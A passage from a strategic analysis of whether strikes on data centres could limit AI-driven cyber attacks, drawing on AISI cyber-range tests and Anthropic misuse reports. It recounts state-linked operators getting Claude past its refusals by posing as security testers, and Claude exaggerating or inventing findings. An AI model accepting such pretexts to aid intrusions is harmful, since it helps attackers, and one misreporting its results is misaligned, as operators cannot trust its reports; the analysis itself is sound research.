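Knowledge is the easiest thing for a cyber unit to store. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their tests of models not yet released had exposed weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These weaknesses are mathematical and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, had already described how the company used a model to find better attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use.

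Finding a cryptographic weakness of this kind may take an enormous amount of inference, but a state that learned of one could keep a record of it and would still have it after the machines that found it were destroyed. Using the weakness might still require a great deal of computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said how much. To prevent such a discovery, an attacker would have to destroy the compute before the work was finished, and also destroy the compute of everyone else who might find it. The two companies found theirs independently. They also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appear to be continuing their tests although the NSA reportedly asked them to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

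Knowledge of a cryptographic weakness stays useful until the targets change their cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations that take longer will stay exposed to anyone who knows the weakness, including a cyber unit that has lost its data centres.

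## Does more inference compute make AI better at attacking networks?

The first premise of the case for a strike is that cyber attacks will need inference while they are being carried out. This combines the claim that attacks go better when the AI behind them can use more inference with the claim that a cyber unit can't carry them out if it loses its inference. Tests on simulated networks strongly support the first claim. The second depends on how real cyber units work, and there is much less evidence about that.

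Heelan's QuickJS experiment covered only exploit writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, has measured how much extra tokens help with a wider range of hacking tasks, up to taking over an entire simulated company network.

### Larger budgets for single hacking tasks

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to give a model a large token budget. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost. That changed with the November 2025 models, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a joint study with the security company Irregular.

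Each organisation ran some of its private tests on models from before and during that month. AISI's tasks ask an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, and range in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring ten years' experience. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, or about 37 million words, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed the earlier record so they could continue. Irregular did something similar. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed.

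The agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even these long runs were cheap. The average AISI run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, while runs on a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100.

Irregular suggests judging the token budget for each attempt by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to work. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. An attacker short of compute would do best to cap each attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest.

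### A logarithmic return on compute

AISI found that success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt:

s = a + b·log10(C)

Here s is the success rate, C is the compute per attempt in tokens, and the constants a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b percentage points to the success rate, and each doubling adds about 0.3b, whatever the starting point.

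To illustrate why budgets matter, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If the formula held exactly, b would be about 18, and every fivefold increase in tokens would add 12.5 percentage points. The model would then succeed 17.5 percent of the time with 10 million tokens and 42.5 percent of the time with 250 million. The first fivefold increase, from 2 million tokens, takes 8 million more per attempt, and the third, from 50 million, takes 200 million more. Halving the budget would lower the success rate by only about 5 points.

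The curve is smooth because it averages over many tasks, each of which needs some minimum amount of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task took millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Each increase in budget therefore lets agents complete more of the longer tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could do with 80 percent reliability from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

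Success rates can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains from more inference compute must eventually level off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on 71 hacking tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Over the last doubling of the token budget, each model's success rate was rising by more than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. The study counted a curve as nearly flat below that rate.

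Two details in their paper weaken the comparison between tokens and fuel. Newer models needed fewer tokens than older ones for the hacking tasks they could solve, so the compute required for a given attack falls over time. Agents in the tests also got feedback on whether they had succeeded, which they won't always get from a real target. AISI notes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work and little where feedback is weak or absent. For much the same reason, Heelan expected exploit writing to industrialise before live intrusion.

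### Attacks on a whole network

Single tasks don't test the hardest part of an intrusion, doing many different things in the right order. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can practise a complete attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has 7 steps.

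Here too, the number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the token budget, as the success rate did. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no extra skill to get this improvement.

Better models made at least as much difference as more compute. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a gain of about 8 steps in eighteen months. If ten times the compute improved that 9.8 by 59 percent, it would add nearly 6 steps, somewhat less than the gain from better models. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged fewer than 2 of the 7 steps.

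These limits lasted only a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

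No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that more tokens stopped helping Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 within the tested range, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview also levelled off, though at much higher performance, and the other three models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

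### Zero Energy and the models of autumn 2026

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many practices that security experts recommend. Its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

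The agents had to gain administrative control of the research network and received no login details. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

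The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. That summer it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On this network, a better model succeeded where the older one had failed, and the next model cut the cost of success by about 60 percent. Anyone striking a rival's AI compute to limit its supply of tokens would therefore have to account for attacks that need fewer tokens every few months, unless defenders make their networks harder to break into at the same pace.

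Still, these results are serious evidence that autonomous attackers depend on inference while they work. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy took most of a day of inference. An agent that lost its data centre ten hours in would stop before finishing, and nobody could have done those ten hours of work in advance without access to the target.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. According to Help Net Security, the test was also easier because AISI had switched off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, the systems lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network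 was small, with no cloud services or real users.

In other ways, AISI's tests may understate what a state could do, because the agents had no human help and a state would combine them with experienced operators. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, which makes the results less representative of public use but perhaps more representative of use by a state that runs its own model.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI's researchers say a real attacker would have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" the defenders, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest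 cybersecurity simulation*.

There is little sign so far that AI is getting better at evading defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical". OpenAI reserves that label for models that can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", which could explain much of the conflict.

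A larger token budget usually means a longer stay inside the target, which gives defenders more time to detect the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a constant 2 percent chance of noticing the agent each hour, and that it always succeeds if unnoticed. An agent that needs 15.4 hours would succeed about 73 percent of the time, and one that needs 42.6 hours about 42 percent. At 10 percent an hour, those figures fall to about 20 percent and 1 percent. Real detection rates vary enormously. Volt Typhoon's operators stayed hidden for years by doing very little, while an agent that tries one thing after another may be far easier to detect. If detection is at all likely, success could stop rising, or even fall, at a much smaller budget than on a test range, where mistakes have no consequences.

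The same arithmetic gives the attacker a reason to want more compute. If defenders respond within hours, an intruder who can't stay hidden has to be quick, and running several agents at once may save time. A force that relied on speed would need its inference during the operation, because the time pressure begins only when the intruder enters the network. AISI's ranges can't show whether an intruder would finish before being stopped, because nobody in them responds to the intrusion. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which makes the tests much more complex and expensive to build.

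### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real operations face defenders and go wrong in ways that exercises on a cyber range do not. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state-linked group relying heavily on AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002.

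The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Human operators chose the targets. The group's own software then divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Claude had been trained to refuse harmful work, so the operators posed as employees of security firms running legitimate tests. Claude surveyed several targets in parallel, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and checked that they worked. It then reported its findings and waited for a person to approve the break-in.

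In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and mapped the network, while people decided whether it could enter the most sensitive systems. In one database theft, Claude spent two to six hours extracting records and sorting them by intelligence value. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests at several per second, faster than any human team could.

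Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In AISI's tests, the software would have shown the agent that it had not yet succeeded.

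The group used mostly standard open-source security tools and little custom malware. The new part was how its software coordinated them, so skilled people could have done each task by hand, though far more slowly.

Anthropic sells Claude, the model the group used, and could see only the work that went through it. The estimate leaves out anything the group did on its own machines or with another company's model, so people may have done more than 10 to 20 percent of the work.

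Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over the ten days after it discovered the campaign. For the group, this had much the same immediate effect as losing a data centre, since the inference stopped. But Anthropic could not take back the detailed notes Claude had kept on the networks, the stolen passwords and the progress of each attack, which allowed other operators to take over. There is also evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusions. Anthropic's account ends too early to show whether those teams carried on without Claude, which would have been the most useful evidence of how much the operation depended on it.

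### A Russian operation in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates, from state services to lone individuals. The most extensive state-linked case in the report, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, defence bodies and embassies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and companies that supply parts for military drones.

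The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied mail from at least eight organisations and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The human operator stepped in mostly to refine the automated workflows.

One of those workflows is better evidence of dependence on inference than anything in the 2025 campaign. AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's malware, and other agents then altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise a hostile tool, because the attackers then had to make a new one. Anthropic argues that this kind of automation shifts the burden back to the defenders. Attackers also can't do all of this work before a war, because they don't know in advance which tools the other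 side will detect. If both sides updated their software within hours, a force that lost its inference would soon have few tools that still worked.

However, the group may well have been able to operate without AI. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2020, years before AI agents could have helped, that service broke into American government departments through updates to SolarWinds software. Without AI, the group would probably go back to rebuilding its tools by hand, which would slow its operations and give defenders longer to respond to each one.

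### Help and dependence

Anthropic measures what AI adds to a cyber operation by the operation's speed, scale and depth. All three can improve a great deal without the unit running the operation becoming dependent on AI. Testing for dependence means estimating what the unit would still achieve if it lost access to AI.

The share of the work that AI does is a poor measure of how much attackers would lose without it. Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the effort in the 2025 campaign. If they would have needed as much effort as Claude to do its share, the same staff without AI could have covered three to six organisations instead of 30. People might work more slowly than this assumes, but they would also waste less time on false findings from AI and could choose the most promising targets. A reduction of that size would ruin a plan to disrupt thousands of businesses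 at once, but it might hardly affect a plan to cut the power to one naval base, particularly if the attackers already had access.

A unit depends more clearly on AI when its people lack the skill to do the work themselves. As its title states, the RAND study by Sperisen and colleagues concludes that AI agents put offensive cyber operations within reach of novices, and Anthropic's cases suggest the same. Anthropic's report describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties with stolen access keys. It also describes an operation, partly run by Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Without a model, attackers like the activist might be unable to do much. The students might lose their source of new flaws but would keep the ones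 they had already found.

This weakens the case for a strike. The attackers who depend most on AI appear to be the least skilled, while the units whose retaliation a state would most fear, such as Volt Typhoon or Russia's foreign intelligence service, learned to work without it. Those units could come to depend on AI if they let their human skills decline. For now, AI seems to help the strongest cyber forces a lot, but they seem to need it only to do many things at once or to keep up with defenders who respond very quickly.

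Both state-linked operations that Anthropic describes also used Claude, an American company's model, on computers outside China and Russia, so bombing data centres in either country would not have interrupted Claude's part in them. Anthropic could stop that part by closing accounts, although some attackers get round such bans by using other people's access. In one criminal case from 2026, hackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

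## How much compute would a cyber campaign need, and how much would survive a strike?

Even if attacks come to depend on inference, a strike can interrupt them only by removing the machines that run it. The second premise of the case for a strike is that this inference needs large, concentrated compute, and the third is that strikes can remove enough of that compute for long enough. Testing both premises requires rough estimates of how many accelerators a campaign would use and how many the rival would have left after a strike.

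### An estimate for one campaign

Suppose a state makes 10,000 attempts to break into networks in one week, with a budget of 50 million tokens for each. This would be a very large campaign, since the Chinese espionage operation of 2025 targeted about 30 organisations. It would use 500 billion tokens, averaging about 830,000 a second. If each attempt used tokens at the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, it would last about ten and a half hours, and roughly 630 attempts would be running at any moment.

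The number of accelerators needed depends on how fast each one works. The best public measurements are for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that one Nvidia B300 chip handled 6,083 tokens a second on programming work by AI agents, which is closer to hacking than ordinary chat is. At that speed, the campaign needs about 136 accelerators, or 17 servers. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares five kinds of chip on the same work. Their speeds range from 1,622 to 8,047 tokens a second, so the campaign would need about 510 of the slowest or 103 of the fastest.

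These speeds probably overstate the GPUs' performance, because some tokens take much less work than others. At every step, an agent has to use the whole record of what it has done so far. The server keeps the results of its earlier reading in memory, so it doesn't have to process the old text again. Engineers call this reused text cached input. vLLM (2026), a post from the developers of a popular program for running models, describes extensive reuse as typical of agents. It reports up to 130,000 total tokens a second per GPU for another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis's speeds for Kimi K3 probably count cached tokens too.

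Prices give a rough idea of how much caching matters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 as $3.00 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output. If 90 percent of the campaign's tokens were cached input, 9 percent new input and 1 percent output, the week would cost about $345,000. If the servers could reuse nothing, it would cost about $1.56 million, or 4.5 times as much. If compute rises in proportion to price, the campaign would then need about 600 accelerators instead of 136.

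SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* reports 3,504 tokens a second per chip for an earlier and smaller model on ordinary chat, where there is presumably little to reuse. At that rate, the campaign would need 236 accelerators, which falls between the other estimates.

The cost of real test runs provides another check on the estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token attack on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The campaign's 500 billion tokens would cover 5,000 such runs, which would cost about $425,000 with Opus, $230,000 with GLM-5.2 or $6,000 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's low price is a little misleading because the model didn't get as far into the network.

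SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running Kimi K3 on B300 chips at $0.10 per million tokens, which implies that each chip rents for about $2.20 an hour. At that rate, $425,000 would rent about 1,150 accelerators for the week. The true number is probably lower, because developers charge for more than hardware. vLLM calculates that serving each of three open models costs between 1/106 and 1/15 of what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.

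The most expensive case worth considering is 10,000 attacks on networks as hard as Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there cost $168, so the campaign would cost about $1.7 million, enough to rent roughly 4,500 accelerators for a week.

A single large American site has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors, according to the Maryland and Sandia estimate. The basic campaign would need about 0.03 percent of that, and the most compute-intensive version about 1 percent. One B300 may equal several of the processors in that estimate, which would make both shares a few times larger but still small.

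### What would need far more

The number of attempts, the tokens per attempt and the speed of each accelerator are the main inputs, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows what happens when one, two or all three change tenfold in the same direction.

| Inputs changed tenfold | Accelerators if the need falls | Accelerators if the need rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 136 |
| One | 14 | 1,360 |
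| Two | 8 | 13,600 |
| Three | 8 | 136,000 |

The low figures stop at 8 because the smallest B300 machine that can run Kimi K3 is a full eight-chip server. The campaign would need 136,000 accelerators only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, and even that is less than a third of that one American site's total.

Some cyber work would need compute on this scale. Tasks that take a skilled person a week need billions of tokens, according to AISI's measurements. At 5 billion tokens each, 10,000 attempts would occupy 13,600 accelerators for a week.

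Searching all widely used software for flaws would take more compute. If a state spent about as much on each of 100,000 programs as the FFmpeg search cost, or $1,000 each, it would use 100 trillion tokens at roughly a dollar per million. Finishing in a week would take about 27,000 accelerators, and the number could be much higher because operating systems and browsers are bigger and better defended than most software. Spread over a year of peacetime, the same search would take about 520 accelerators, and the state would already have a stockpile of flaws when a war started.

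Reading stolen documents could also take a lot of compute. A petabyte of plain text is about 250 trillion tokens, and reading it through once within a week would take at least 68,000 accelerators. But few thefts are nearly that large, and the work is repetitive enough that a small tool built in advance might do most of it.

So the second premise is false for a campaign of 10,000 break-ins, unless the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. It is more plausible for very large searches done quickly, but a state could do many of those before the fighting began.

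### Breadth and depth

A force that has lost most of its compute can give each attempt fewer tokens or make fewer attempts. Under AISI's logarithmic formula, every tenfold cut in the compute for each attempt lowers the success rate by the same b percentage points, so a 90 percent cut lowers it by b points and a 99 percent cut by 2b. If the force instead keeps the compute for each attempt constant, its success rate stays the same, but the number of attempts it can run at once falls in proportion to the compute it has lost.

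For AISI's illustrative model, which succeeds 30 percent of the time with 50 million tokens, b is about 18. The table applies this value to the campaign of 10,000 attempts.

| Compute left | Successes if the force makes fewer attempts | Successes if it gives each attempt fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 (10,000 attempts at 30%) | 3,000 (10,000 attempts at 30%) |
| 10% | 300 (1,000 attempts at 30%) | about 1,200 (10,000 attempts at 12%) |
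| 1% | 30 (100 attempts at 30%) | none |

The last entry is "none" because the formula gives a negative success rate at 500,000 tokens. Most tasks require a minimum amount of work before an agent makes any progress, so reducing the token budget eventually stops helping.

A force left with a tenth of its compute would get more break-ins by cutting the token budget for each attempt than by making fewer attempts, because many easy targets need few tokens. A force that wanted particular targets would instead make fewer attempts and give each one its full budget. Even with 1 percent of its compute, it could make 100 attempts in the week, each as likely to succeed as before. A strike on compute therefore reduces the number of attempts a force can make at full budget more than the chance that each succeeds, provided the same model is still available afterwards.

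Losing breadth could still hurt an attacker a good deal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects states and criminals to use AI more to scale up existing tactics than to find new flaws, according to its annual review, as reported in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If the centre is right, AI mostly adds breadth, which a state would lose along with its compute.

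But the losses in the table cover only the compute that the cyber units use, a tiny part of the national total. If a country had 471,000 accelerators and its cyber units had first claim on them, an attacker would have to destroy about 99.97 percent of them before the basic campaign ran short.

### A model that fits in one server

Such small clusters are useful only if a good enough model can run on them. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with a much larger final stage of training, so it is the same size as K3 and should run on similar hardware.

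Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* says the model's files take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, which is too much for an ordinary home computer. The earlier K3 needs at least one eight-chip B300 server or two servers with the older B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that runs it.

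K3 fits on one server but may not run well there. Umans says the smallest setups useful for a real service are larger, and Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators. K3's files take up about 1,560 of a B300 server's 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves less than 750 for the cached records of all the jobs in progress. Seventeen isolated servers would probably be slower than 17 linked ones. At a third of the measured speed, the campaign would need 51 servers, which is still a small number for a state.

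Chinese forces might not need American chips for this either. Huawei says several of its Ascend systems could run K3.1 Pro from the day the weights came out (IT之家, *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶*, 2026).

Moonshot deliberately weakened its new Kimi model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, better than its predecessor but below the 90.5 percent scored by a similar version without that precaution.

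Public tests give some idea of how far K3.1 Pro is behind the strongest models. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. In results reproduced by IT之家, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, compared with 91.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original K3 had scored 32 percent in a government test that summer. The testers may have used different settings, so the difference between the two scores is an uncertain measure of how much K3.1 Pro improved on K3.

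*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint government study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much capability a force would have lost if only K3 had survived a strike in July. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. On ExploitBench, K3 never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

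AISI found that the Chinese open models it tested before K3 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A force that had to fall back on open models would lose months of progress in hacking ability, but it would still have better tools than any cyber force had in 2025.

States can also improve open models themselves. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models to suit their intelligence needs instead of developing their own from scratch. An intelligence service with a good collection of hacking data might be able to restore some of the ability that Moonshot removed.

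### What attackers already use

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap, efficient open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some of the attacks took services offline or breached systems.

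These attacks were simple. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try lists of weak or easily guessed passwords. The NCSC said the weaknesses were often the result of years of neglect, and that attackers could now find them in minutes. This is good evidence that attackers can cause trouble on a large scale without much compute of their own, but we can infer little from it about whether cheap models would work against a well-defended power company.

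Criminals can also buy much of this as a service. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell custom models, AI hacking services and models whose safeguards have been broken.

A strike on the rival's own data centres would not cut off its resold access to American models, and it would not have cut off the Claude accounts used in the two state-linked espionage operations. To end that access, the companies that run the models would have to find and close the accounts, which they can do in peacetime.

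### Where the surviving compute would be

A cluster for the basic campaign would be hard to find. At the large American site, each processor accounts for about 1.6 kilowatts of power, so the cluster's 136 processors would draw about 220 kilowatts, or perhaps twice that with newer chips. According to the Modern War Institute article on data centres, a traditional centre, not built for AI, can draw 20 megawatts or more. The cluster would use one or two percent of that, although it would still need the right cooling. A military base, a university or a private company could house it and look no different from above.

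The servers don't have to be in one place, because each attempt to break into a network is a separate job. A state could spread them over several buildings, or put a few racks in a shipping container with a generator and cooling equipment and move it when necessary. An ordinary home broadband line could carry all the text in the campaign, which comes to about 3 megabytes a second, even counting the cached text that never leaves the servers.

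An attacker might find some of these places through spies or intercepted communications. But it would have to find nearly all of them, and it would have trouble telling whether it had succeeded.

Data centres in third countries are easier to find but harder to attack. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, and the United States targeted this practice with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Modern War Institute article discusses Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where American, Chinese and other companies have invested heavily in data centres. An American strike there would be an attack on a country outside the conflict and could destroy American as well as Chinese property.

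States sometimes attack data centres in other countries. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026 and damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later. It then named eighteen technology companies as legitimate targets. But the data centres it hit were in countries hosting American bases that Iran was already attacking.

Diplomatic pressure would be a less drastic way than a strike to cut off compute abroad. The Modern War Institute article calls a Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but says Beijing might use pressure to deny American companies access to data centres there. Washington could do the same to Chinese companies. But a government under pressure from both sides might take weeks to decide, and the first wave of retaliation could be over by then.

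### Could strikes deny a rival AI altogether?

The United States and China probably couldn't deny each other advanced AI by bombing data centres, even if they were willing to accept the danger. They could delay it, most likely by a few years at best.

Growth is one reason the damage from a strike might not last. Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it. If construction continues on schedule, the country will install as much compute over the next year as it had before the strike. With the 10 percent that survived, it will then have 110 percent of its original stock. A strike might frighten private investors away from new data centres, but a government that thought AI important enough to fight over would have a good reason to pay for them itself.

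The victim could also concentrate its remaining compute. Before a strike, the leading AI project might have only 15 percent of the country's compute, with the rest spread among competitors and other users. If the strike destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gave the project nine-tenths of what survived, the project would have 9 percent of the original stock, only 40 percent less than it had before. Researchers would also keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, and a strike couldn't erase the methods they had already found.

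An attacker could get a longer delay by destroying the few factories that make and package the most advanced chips. This works best early, because a country that has already installed the chips it needs can do without new ones for a while. The attacker could also keep bombing new data centres as they opened. Either way, it would have to hit dozens of sites, many of them in a nuclear-armed country, and keep attacking for as long as it wanted the delay to last. This would be harder for China than for the United States, because the United States has far more compute to destroy and China depends on chips imported from some of the same factories.

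To limit cyber retaliation, an attacker needs an outage that lasts weeks, not years. Destroying chip factories would not help in that period, because the accelerators already installed would keep running. Even a strike that destroyed 90 percent of a stock of 471,000 processors would leave about 47,000, enough to run the basic campaign more than 300 times over.

Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker could plausibly destroy enough compute to set back a rival's AI industry. But to stop a determined cyber force from using AI at all, it would have to find and hit almost all of the rival's compute, including small clusters that look like any other computer room.

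### Stronger models and competing demands

Supporters of a strike can reply that counting accelerators ignores the quality of the models. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights secret, and they and their governments have a reason to store the weights at a few large, well-guarded sites to prevent theft. If a strike destroyed those sites, the cyber units would have to make do with a model like K3.1 Pro.

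This is a better argument for a strike than one based on the number of tokens. The Zero Energy results suggest that a rival forced back one generation could fail against well-defended targets, however many accelerators survived. A strike would then reduce the difficulty of the targets the rival could breach, as well as the number it could attack.

But a government can avoid this loss if it prepares. Even if its best model were ten times the size of Kimi K3, one copy would fit on about 80 B300 chips, which a military base could house. Every extra copy makes theft more likely, so a cautious government might keep very few in peacetime and make more as a crisis grew. The strike would work best against a government that had not anticipated it, or one that worried more about theft than about an attack.

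The cyber units would also have to compete for the surviving compute with the rest of the military, which would want it for reconnaissance, logistics and targeting. If the armed forces wanted 100,000 accelerators and only 5,000 survived, giving everyone the same share of what they asked for would leave the basic campaign with about 7 accelerators (less than one full server) instead of 136.

If leaders gave the cyber units priority, however, they would have to set aside only 136 of the 5,000 accelerators, less than 3 percent. They might refuse, since commanders under missile attack could decide that air defence matters more than breaking into foreign companies. But if the government's main aim was to retaliate through cyberspace, it could easily spare that many. Competition for accelerators would become severe only if a strike left a few hundred, or if the cyber units also needed thousands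 to search for new flaws as the war went on.

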